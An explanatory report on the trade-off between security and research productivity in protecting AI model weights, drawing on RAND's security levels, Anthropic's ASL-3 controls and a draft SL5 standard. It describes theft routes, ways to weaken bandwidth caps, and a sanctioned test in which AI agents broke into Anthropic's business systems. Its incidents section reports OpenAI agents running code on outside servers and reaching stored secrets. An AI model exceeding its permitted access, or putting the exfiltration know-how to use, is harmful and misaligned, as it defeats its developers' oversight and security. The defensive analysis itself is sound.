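# The trade-off between strong security and organisational productivity, with AI model weights as the main case

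## What are model weights, and who might steal them?

The trade-off between security and productivity arises because protective measures tend to slow down the work of the organisation that adopts them. A security measure usually works by stopping people from doing something, such as opening a file, copying it or taking a laptop home, and some of those people have a good reason to do it. Hospitals, laboratories and ordinary offices all have this problem. It is especially acute for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the files that hold their models' weights are among the most valuable things they own, and their own researchers and engineers work with those files all the time.

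### What the weights are

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. They start out more or less random. A training program then runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly each time the model predicts the text badly. The model's abilities, from translating a letter to writing a computer program, depend on the final weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run or alter the model.

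Model weights are expensive to produce. In a study of how AI developers could protect their weights, the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The weights are the product of that spending, the training data and the technical improvements used in the run. A rival who wanted to reproduce the weights without stealing them would have to gather all of these again.

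A thief needs much less, only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process; a thousand make about 750 words). A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

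The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A paying customer normally reaches a model over the internet, so every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can log the request, screen it for signs of misuse, refuse it or close the account, but can do none of this with a stolen copy. Training builds some safeguards into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards through further training. The developer cannot get the copy back, and may not even notice that it exists, because the original files remain in place.

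Some developers publish their weights, so those weights don't need protecting from theft. Others keep their weights private and want to prevent exfiltration (the movement of data out of an organisation's systems without permission). Their weights are harder to steal than their research ideas in one respect, because a leading model's weights take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and a thief has to move them as data, whereas an engineer can remember an idea.

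### Routes to theft

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker might get at the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems of some kind. Most of the vectors fall under four broad routes.

Outside hackers look for flaws in a company's software that let them run their own commands on its machines. Many of these are old flaws that the company has failed to repair. The more valuable kind is the zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Hackers can also steal credentials, the passwords and digital keys that identify staff to the system, often by tricking an employee into handing them over. The company also buys software, equipment and services from other firms, and attackers can exploit a weakness in any of these. Finally, insiders, who have legitimate access, can steal the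 weights themselves or be used by a thief. RAND's examples include bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job interview. RAND also lists attacks as extreme as armed break-in and military takeover, and some that are surprisingly cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into.

These routes tend to overlap. The machines that hold the weights have to accept instructions from staff accounts, because staff train, test and run the model. An intruder in the company's network can try to defeat the access controls, but it is often easier to take over an account that already has permission. The breach of LastPass, a password storage company, started on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in a media program. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. Once an attacker controls an employee's computer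 and credentials, the company's systems have little evidence to distinguish the attacker from the employee.

This is why RAND treats insiders and many outsiders as one problem. Measures that limit what a dishonest employee can do also limit an outsider who poses as an honest one. RAND gives no figure for how many outside attacks take this form. Some attacks don't use staff accounts, such as taking a forgotten copy of the weights from a badly protected machine, or trying to reconstruct the model from its answers to a great many questions. Still, for a large share of the listed attacks, the damage depends on what a single member of staff can do. If one engineer can copy the weights to an outside server, anyone who bribes, threatens or hacks that engineer can do the same.

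### Least privilege and its cost

The usual remedy is the rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs. RAND includes it in the lowest of its security levels.

If only the two people who run payroll can open an office's salary file, a manager in another department who needs one figure for a budget has to ask them for it. If one is on holiday and the other doesn't answer until after lunch, the manager loses a morning waiting for a figure that would have taken a minute to look up without the rule. That is a productivity loss, meaning useful work lost because of a security measure. Waiting is the simplest form. Others are extra steps, abandoned tasks, colleagues who stop working together, and staff who leave for an employer with fewer rules.

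In the same office, a thief who gets the manager's password can't read the salary file, because the manager has no access to it. The restriction that protects the file can also get in the way of the manager's work. In an AI company, the restricted file is the weights, and the people without access may include researchers whose job is to experiment on them.

### RAND's five security levels

How much of this a company should accept depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND divided attackers into five classes by their money, skill and staff, and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives one measure from each level.

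| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Staff log in with a second proof of identity besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers and never go on personal computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult |
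| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Nobody may bring a device near the machines that store the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights that are not in live use sit behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside world |

To assign security measures to levels, RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each of the 38 vectors against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND then placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using the attack it guards against. The experts rated eight of the vectors infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger two, so a company needs to guard against those eight only if it worries about attackers such as foreign intelligence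 services.

Those services are large. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and testimony in which the FBI director implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. Even such states rarely carry out operations of the very top class. Few defenders have seen one, which is part of why they are hard to defend against.

The requirements grow quickly towards the top of the scale, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND warns that SL4 requires significantly greater compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to track down a critical fault. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that a company would probably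 need help from the national security community to get there. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it is meant to withstand.

All of this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, staff of leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats. It offers the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. But SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, so a company that wants protection from its own staff needs at least SL3.

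The experts disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. On either view, the measures unique to SL5 add very little security, because they are either unnecessary or ineffective against the attackers they are meant to stop. They are worth adopting only if the truth lies somewhere between these views. Unsurprisingly, the most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were the ones experts expected to seriously harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture.

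### Known incidents

By RAND's count, the weights of a model that was among the best of its time have leaked irretrievably once or, on a looser reading, twice. The cases are a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in, because Meta had shared its weights with outside researchers and Mistral had shared its own with early customers.

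Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from over 100 experts, knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights from a developer's own systems as of December 2025. Thefts may still have happened. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A careful thief would also copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so the developer might not notice.

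In the incidents of 2026, people, and in one case software, got further inside AI companies than they should have. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents ran code on 41 servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

In October federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. The device was inside some toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to ABC News's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras had placed the engineer near the room half a dozen times, though the engineer was not authorised to enter it. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source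 code or customer data. The authorities did not detail in the criminal complaint what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings. If the charge is true, the engineer was an insider trying to record conversations, which no restriction on access to the weights would have protected.

In the other October case, Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, used AI agents to look for weaknesses at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to test its systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in that time the agents found ways in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had entered a limited set of business systems and said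 that they never reached the weights. By its account, relayed in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up.

The two companies dispute how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic's account is consistent with it guarding its own software better than its office tools, but the account leaves open whether a hostile intruder could have used the messages and staff records to impersonate someone with more access. The intrusion also shows that RAND's scores are a little out of date. They reflect what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and in this intrusion a very young company used AI agents to do in half a day what might once have taken a skilled team much longer.

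Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access on the day of the report. It also disabled the affected business software until the suppliers confirmed their repairs, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), so employees who relied on that software had to work without it.

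## Which restrictions on access to weights slow researchers down, and how?

Most employees of an AI company never need access to the weights. A lawyer who uses the company's model to summarise a contract sends it a request and gets an answer back, as a customer would, while the weights stay on the servers. Plenty of research works the same way. A researcher testing how well a model answers chemistry questions only has to send it questions. Restrictions on access to the weights barely slow these people down. The restrictions mainly affect a smaller group whose work needs the weights themselves, and how much they slow that work depends on what those people are trying to do.

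### Work that needs the weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for reaching RAND's highest security level, lists four kinds of work that need direct access to model weights: training, fine-tuning, running the model, and interpretability research.

A training run lasts weeks or months, and the program periodically saves a copy of the weights so that a crash doesn't destroy the work. Engineers write most of the code beforehand, then monitor the run. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, which teaches a finished model something specific, such as how to follow instructions. Researchers repeat it many times with small variations, and each attempt produces a new set of weights for the company to protect.

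Most people who work with a model don't need its weights themselves, because they can send their questions to the machines that have the weights and run the model. The main exceptions are engineers who try to make the model run faster or more cheaply.

Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its answers, and they can learn very little about this from the answers alone. They record the numbers the model computes along the way, look for patterns, and change some of the numbers to see whether the answer changes.

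A one-day wait for access does little harm to a planned training run, because the engineers know well in advance what they will need. Much shorter delays hurt debugging and interpretability work. If a training run suddenly starts producing nonsense, an engineer will want to inspect it immediately, and usually can't say beforehand which numbers will matter.

### Controls on devices and code

The mildest restriction is to keep weights off staff laptops, which RAND already expects at SL2. A thief then can't get the weights by stealing or hacking a single laptop, and researchers lose little more than the ability to work offline. But in the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) noted that some researchers still had weights on their own machines. Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were only just completing SL2.

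Anthropic has described a stricter set of controls, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in some detail. ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which requires the company to strengthen its protections as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 belongs to a different scale from RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed the security part of ASL-3 to keep the weights from most attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not from states that specifically target the company.

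Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a few of the more than 100 new controls. One is software allowlisting, which lets staff devices run only programs the company has approved. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program hidden inside it won't start, though Anthropic claims only that this blocks less sophisticated malware.

A list of approved programs slows researchers down when they want a program that isn't on it. A researcher who finds a promising new charting tool, for example, has to request it and wait for someone on the security team to check it. The restriction applies to everyone with a company laptop, including staff such as lawyers who never work with the weights.

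How much the list slows researchers down also depends on how detailed it is. A company can approve whole applications, or it can go down to individual scripts (short programs) and code libraries. The American government's catalogue of security controls, on which Thiergart and colleagues base their draft, allows either. If the list covers only applications, researchers can run any script inside an approved programming tool and will hardly notice the rule, but an attacker can use the same tool to run a malicious script. Including scripts in the list closes that gap, but it interrupts researchers constantly because they write and change scripts all day.

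Anthropic also requires extra review of some changes to the code repositories that hold weights or security software. Programmers have to sign their changes cryptographically, which proves whose account made them, and a named team is responsible for each of the most sensitive parts. With these measures, an attacker who has taken over one programmer's account can't quietly add a line that sends the weights elsewhere. But programmers have to wait for a reviewer, who has to interrupt other work. Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help with routine reviews, and judged that the measures did not significantly slow its engineers. It gave no figures, but the claim is plausible, since only some changes get the extra review.

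The company also pays for security staff. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to need roughly 5 to 10% of its employees, and in May 2025 it had 5.2% in security and closely related roles. Managers can see that cost in the payroll, but the minutes researchers lose to waiting don't appear in any budget, so a company can easily underestimate them.

### Two-party control

Two-party control affects research more directly. An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, write down a reason, and get a second person to approve the request on the spot. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

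A thief with an engineer's password still lacks the key, and also has to get a second employee to approve a request. A dishonest engineer has to lie to a colleague and leave a written record of the lie. The rule also gives the security team less activity to watch, because fewer people have access at any given moment.

This restriction interrupts any work that needs the weights at short notice. Anthropic gives no figures for how often its staff make access requests or how long these take, so the numbers in the following example are illustrative.

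Suppose 200 researchers each make two requests a day, and each request takes the requester 10 minutes, including the time to stop work and get back into it, and the approver 3 minutes. The 400 requests then take about 87 hours a day. If the approvers come from the same group and everyone works eight hours a day, that is 5.4% of the group's 1,600 working hours, or the full-time work of about eleven researchers.

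The company can bring this down in several ways.

| Arrangement | Hours a day | Share of labour | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two requests per researcher per day | 87 | 5.4% | Each approval covers one task |
| One request a day, covering both tasks | 43 | 2.7% | Each approval opens more at once, and the approver knows less about how the requester will use it |
| One request a week | 9 | 0.5% | Permission stays open at night and at weekends |
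| Two requests a day, but only 50 researchers have access | 22 | 1.4% | Attackers have fewer accounts to aim at, but they know which ones matter |

Longer grants save the most time but give up the most security. If a normal grant lasts two hours, a researcher who makes two requests a day has access for 20 hours in a working week. A week-long grant gives access for 168 hours, over eight times as long, and the researcher isn't working for most of them. An intruder who takes over the account on a Saturday night can use that access without anyone's approval.

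Batching requests is a less disruptive compromise, but it works only for people who know in the morning what they will need in the afternoon. Researchers fine-tuning a series of models usually know this, but those tracing a fault usually don't. They will either make a second request anyway or ask for more than they need as a precaution.

Reducing the number of people with access improves security in most respects, since a thief has fewer employees to bribe, threaten or hack, but it slows research. If each of the 150 researchers without access spends 15 minutes a day asking a colleague to run something for them, that adds 37.5 hours a day, and the total rises back to about 59 hours, or 3.7% of labour. Those with access also spend time running other people's code, possibly without reading it closely, which undoes some of the security gain.

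The 5.4% excludes time spent waiting for approval. If an approver takes 20 minutes to respond and the requester can't do anything useful in the meantime, the 400 requests waste another 133 hours a day and the total rises to nearly 14% of labour. People fill some of the wait with other work, so the true figure would be between the two. It would be higher for requests made in the evening or from a distant time zone, when approvers are asleep.

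The burden also depends on who may approve requests. If 200 people share the approvals, each spends six minutes a day on them, but if only five people may approve, each handles 80 requests and spends four hours a day. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would push companies towards having few approvers, because it requires one of a small class of specially vetted staff to take part in every two-person approval involving protected weights.

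In three minutes, an approver can check that a reason sounds sensible, but can't read the code that the requester is about to run. If reading the code took 30 minutes, the total would be 267 hours a day, or almost 17% of labour. A three-minute approval therefore mainly guards against a stolen account, and a review that could catch a clever colleague would take about three times as much total labour.

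### The staff whom ASL-3 leaves out

Even a careful approver checks the request, not what happens afterwards. An engineer with a good reason to use the weights could get permission and then copy them during the permitted hours without failing any check. Shortly before ASL-3 came into use, Anthropic changed the wording of its policy to make clear that it did not promise protection against such a person.

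Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 31 March, committed the company to controls against "most insider risk". The only exception was for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2, which replaced it on 14 May, limited this commitment to "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them.

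The new version also defined a sophisticated insider, unusually, by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who "can request time-limited access" to them. A skilled hacker in the accounts department who has no such access therefore counts as a basic insider. The change is in a footnote, and the main text of both versions lists internal employees among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop.

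The number of people this excludes depends on who may ask for access and which systems count as processing weights, and the footnote specifies neither. In the illustrative company above, all 200 researchers would be out of scope. RAND's SL3 does cover disgruntled employees, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on this point.

Under the exclusion, these staff still have to use the security keys and write the justifications, but Anthropic doesn't claim its controls would reliably stop them. This also weakens protection against outsiders, because a criminal gang can take over an engineer's account. Anthropic counts such gangs as in scope, so it has to rely on the second approver, the short duration of each permission and the software controls on the laptop to tell the gang from the engineer.

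The policy's stated reason for excluding states that specifically target the company is that they would gain little extra ability to do harm from a model at this level. That reasoning is harder to apply to an ordinary employee, who could sell the weights to anyone.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its own policy, and writes in a personal capacity. Some staff thought ASL-3 should prevent even skilled technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought it was never meant to stop such people. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without some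 of its newer measures, such as limits on outgoing data.

This is the opinion of one insider, who argued for loosening the policy's commitments. But it is plausible, because a company can't stop authorised staff from taking the weights unless it controls what they do while they have access, as well as who gets access.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

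### The weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues set out what it might take to control authorised staff as well. They wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They thank contributors including OpenAI's head of security, a former head of security at Google DeepMind and several Anthropic staff, who don't necessarily endorse every rule.

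The design's outer layer is a hardened area called a Red Zone, which may be a data centre or an office. The Red Zone contains a computer network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains the weight enclave, an isolated group of machines that hold the weights and run only approved code.

Some of the most disruptive rules apply to the whole Red Zone, so they also affect researchers who never touch the weights. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls. At least two authorised people have to be present at all times, so an engineer who wants to check a failing run at midnight has to find a second person to come along. Anyone without the highest of five internal clearances needs a cleared colleague beside them throughout.

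Some good researchers would presumably decline to go through the clearance process. Candidates fill in a long disclosure form and go through interviews, and the company screens them again every 13 months. Staff at the upper levels have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the top level also accept limits on where they may work afterwards. Thiergart also said in the talk that AI companies employ many technical staff who are not American citizens, and that the government's clearance process is too slow for the industry.

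Disconnecting the machines from the internet stops an intruder from controlling them remotely, but it also stops researchers from using them to look up an error message or download a code library. Any outside data has to go through a separate holding area, where software screens it for material meant to corrupt a model and a person reviews what the software flags. A download that takes seconds elsewhere could take hours or days.

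### Why the coding rule hurts exploratory research most

Thiergart and colleagues' draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so researchers can't type a few lines there, see the result at once and decide what to type next. The company has to test and cryptographically sign all code before it enters the enclave, and the AI chips there won't run code without a valid signature. This stops an engineer with full permission to use the weights from simply typing a command that copies them.

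The slowdown depends on how many times a researcher needs to see a result before writing the next piece of code. An investigation with *n* steps, each requiring time *t* for work and a delay *d* for testing and signing, takes *n* × (*t* + *d*).

If approving code takes two hours, a 30-day training run that needs approval once takes less than 0.3% longer. An interpretability researcher, though, might run 40 five-minute experiments in a row. Waiting for approval before each one would increase the total time from 3 hours and 20 minutes to over 83 hours, or more than ten working days.

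The researcher could submit the experiments in five groups of eight, which would cut the total to about 13 hours. But they would have to choose all eight experiments in a group before seeing the result of the first, and many of them would turn out to be pointless.

A better approach is to approve a flexible tool once and let researchers change its settings, such as which part of the model to record. However, someone could combine several harmless operations into a harmful one. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and note in their draft that current AI chips lack a defence against it. They suggest having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or allowing only larger, ready-made operations that the company has already verified. Either remedy removes some of the flexibility that made the tool useful, and they leave open whether such checks are feasible for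 interpretability work.

To compensate, the draft allows much freer work in the part of the isolated network outside the enclave. Researchers can run less dangerous models there, as well as code that hasn't been through full human review, as long as that code stays on confined machines with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind automated research, in which an AI model writes and runs experiments. The most capable model can plan an experiment inside the enclave, and weaker models can run it outside.

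This helps a researcher who is testing a new training method on a small model. It helps much less with studying the inner workings of the most capable model, because that model's weights can't leave the enclave and a smaller model may work differently. The restriction also slows some safety research. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) describes interpretability as an important part of how it checks whether its models behave as intended. A strict coding rule that makes the weights harder to steal could therefore also make it harder for researchers to understand the model.

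### Anthropic's trial of an isolated environment

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a February 2026 plan for a small "mock secure research environment", with isolated networks and physical security, to show how these restrictions would affect productivity. In May the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into more general security improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

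By October the team had nevertheless built prototype environments and was running work in them to test how much they reduced productivity. Its public update gives no figure. The team also mostly left out physical controls, so a figure from these prototypes would not include the productivity lost to escorts, two-person rules and a ban on phones.

Anthropic plans to put some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. This is a sensible place to start because running a finished model requires far less new code than research does.

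## Can limiting outgoing data protect weights without restricting people?

Controls on access and code protect the weights by restricting what staff can do with them, whereas an outbound bandwidth limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit works because the weights are far larger than almost anything else that needs to leave those systems. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is as large as about 300 million pages. If the cap lets text through freely but the weights would take months to transfer, researchers can query the model all day without asking a colleague for approval. Even an intruder who has taken over every computer behind the cap can't get the weights out quickly.

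### How long a theft would take

The time needed to remove the weights, *T*, is their size, *W*, divided by the permitted rate, *r*:

*T* = *W* / *r*

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the company wants stealing them to take at least a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the cap on outgoing data has to be about 32 kilobytes a second. At 4 bytes per token, that allows roughly 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words, a second. A person reading 250 words a minute reads about four words a second, so this is enough for about 1,400 people to read the model's answers continuously.

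A year is a cautious target. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks by their speed. The fastest finish before anyone can intervene, those that take days or weeks give the security team a chance to stop them, and those that take months or years may deliver a model no longer worth having. A company that trusted its alarms could aim for a month instead and set the cap twelve times as high.

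The formula assumes the thief uses the whole cap. Normally the company's own traffic takes up part of it, and people would notice if that traffic stopped. But the company has to set the cap high enough for its busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity the rest of the time.

A cap on outgoing data protects weights much less once AI agents, which use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves, replace human readers. If a company's internal agents send out 10 million tokens a second, the cap has to be at least 40 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte can leave in about 7 hours.

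| Tokens sent out per second | Data rate | Time to remove 1 terabyte | Time to remove 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 32 kilobytes a second | 1 year | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 400 kilobytes a second | 29 days | 145 days |
| 1 million | 4 megabytes a second | 3 days | 14 days |
| 10 million | 40 megabytes a second | 7 hours | 35 hours |

Research on compression, including *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026), shows that attackers can shrink model weights before sending them out. The safe cap on outgoing data is therefore lower than one based on the original file size.

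### From a forum post to a hardware cap

Specialists already knew of the idea when Ryan Greenblatt wrote it up in February 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Greenblatt, who said he had no expertise in security, gave a 25% chance that an upload cap could fairly cheaply force thieves to break into the data centre in person, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

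Greenblatt's case depended on how much text a model would produce in its lifetime. A company that expected a model to write far more text than it had learned from would do better to spend more on training a better model first. On this reasoning, the total output of a company's best model should be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and compression could remove much of that difference.

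As an example, Greenblatt supposed that GPT-6 would have 100 terabytes of weights and write a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people. If compression shrank the text to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes in total, a tenth of the size of the weights. Small experiments for the post got below one bit per token, but a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures.

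In a note added later to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt called the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because developers, particularly OpenAI, had started to build smaller models and run them for longer on each question. Longer runs produce more text, but this had a limited effect on the argument because most of the extra text is the model's reasoning, which users don't usually need to receive.

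Anthropic adopted "preliminary" bandwidth controls in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, and described them as more experimental than its other measures. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to stop a theft, but did not claim that they already were. In the meantime, unusual bandwidth use could alert the security team, and the company's systems could block the suspicious traffic.

The more immediate benefit was that Anthropic learned how its own data moved. A company needs to know what leaves its systems and why before it can set a limit that won't accidentally cut off somebody's work. Anthropic called the controls a "forcing function" for finding this out, and said the knowledge had helped it detect and respond to intruders. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists bandwidth controls first among the notable protections for its "multi-terabyte" weights. It claims only that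 the controls make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

In the draft SL5 standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues go further and call for hardware to enforce the cap at the edge of the weight enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft. An intruder who controls the software can raise a software limit, but can't make a slow cable carry more data. The draft gives no figure for the cap and leaves each company to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It also states that the approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the company needs other controls.

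### Where the productivity cost returns

The isolated network in the draft doesn't serve customers, so all its outgoing data goes to the company's own researchers and their AI agents. But the automated research that Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind would presumably involve enormous numbers of agents writing code and reading each other's results. The assumption that outputs are small is therefore least safe in the case they designed the cap for. To bring 10 million tokens a second under the one-year limit, the company would have to cut its outgoing data by a factor of about 1,250.

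Research logs can be even larger than text. Suppose an interpretability researcher records a million two-byte numbers for every token a model processes. That is 2 megabytes per token, which would take about a minute to cross the boundary at 32 kilobytes a second. The record of a 1,000-token conversation would take more than 17 hours, even if nobody else was using the connection.

During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Saving a checkpoint inside the enclave doesn't count towards the cap on outgoing data. But sending one to another site over the network would take a year, because the cap slows a legitimate copy as much as a stolen one of the same size.

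The cap most hinders training spread over several sites, which a company might want if no single site has enough chips or electricity. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites regularly exchange proposed changes to the weights, called gradients, which can take up as much space as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one facility and forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, such as storage drives.

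A vehicle that delivers 100 terabytes on drives after an eight-hour journey moves data at an average of about 3.5 gigabytes a second, roughly 100,000 times the one-year cap, but nothing arrives until the vehicle does. With one delivery a day, sites that would otherwise exchange gradients every minute, or 1,440 times a day, can exchange them only once. Between deliveries the copies of the model can diverge, which wastes some of the computing.

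Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule, or may need substantially different methods. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with gradients physically delivered between sites once a day. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Daily delivery may suit it better than other training because each site could do a lot of practice between deliveries, but the draft reports no trial of this method.

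Physical delivery also takes staff time and creates a new risk, because a thief could steal the drive holding the weights once it leaves the enclave. Encryption makes the drive useless without the key, so the company has to protect the key separately as well as guard the drive in transit. This burden seems modest for occasional transfers, such as taking a finished model to another data centre. But it could rule out training across several sites if the training depends on constant exchange between them.

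### Keeping data inside the enclave

One remedy in the draft is to move work that uses a lot of data into the enclave. If the program that analyses the researcher's recordings runs next to the model, the recordings never have to leave the enclave. However, the enclave bans interactive coding, so the researcher can't code interactively there. A cap on outgoing data can therefore restrict people indirectly, by pushing their work into the place where they have the least freedom. The security team also has more machines and more code to vet.

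Greenblatt suggested a milder arrangement, with a middle zone beside the data centre where approved researchers could use the model heavily. The company would limit what left the zone, but much research data would never need to leave it. Researchers would keep more of their freedom but would have to work through machines in the zone.

The draft's other remedy is to send less data. The company can remove the model's reasoning from its answers, send totals instead of full results, or have the model send a plan that weaker models outside can carry out. Combining these methods multiplies the savings. If nine-tenths of the 10 million tokens a second are reasoning, removing them leaves 1 million a second. If the model then sends plans a hundredth as long as the finished work, the flow falls to 10,000 tokens a second, close to the one-year cap.

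Each saving has a cost:

- **Removing the reasoning** makes it harder to see why an agent made a mistake, or to check whether it was misbehaving. Greenblatt proposed keeping the reasoning inside and letting a monitoring AI flag passages for human review.
- **Sending totals** hides detail. A researcher who gets an average score can't see the handful of strange results behind it, and has to go back to the enclave for them.
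- **Sending plans** means that weaker models do the detailed work, so the company gets less use out of the model it is protecting.

### Smaller answers and checked answers

A company that sells access to its model can't set the cap on outgoing data below what its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about a terabyte. On those figures, a cap alone would delay theft of the weights by about a day. Researchers have been looking for ways to tighten the cap that mainly require more computation rather than more work from staff.

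One way to reduce outgoing data is to compress the model's answers. A weaker model, whose theft would matter less, runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts each word of the answer. The inner side sends only corrections to those predictions, and the outer side rebuilds the exact text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapting the weaker model to the subject halved the size of the compressed text. Chatbot conversations shrank to about 9% of their original size, and Rinberg estimates that this would stretch a one-day theft of the weights to about ten days.

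Asking the main model to rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems as briefly as possible shrank them to about 3% of their original size, though the customer no longer gets the original wording. In a more extreme version, a weaker model drafts an answer and asks the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions, so the stronger model only has to send out ten bits. This recovered 23 to 72% of the performance difference between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. Rinberg says the method isn't reliable enough for real use.

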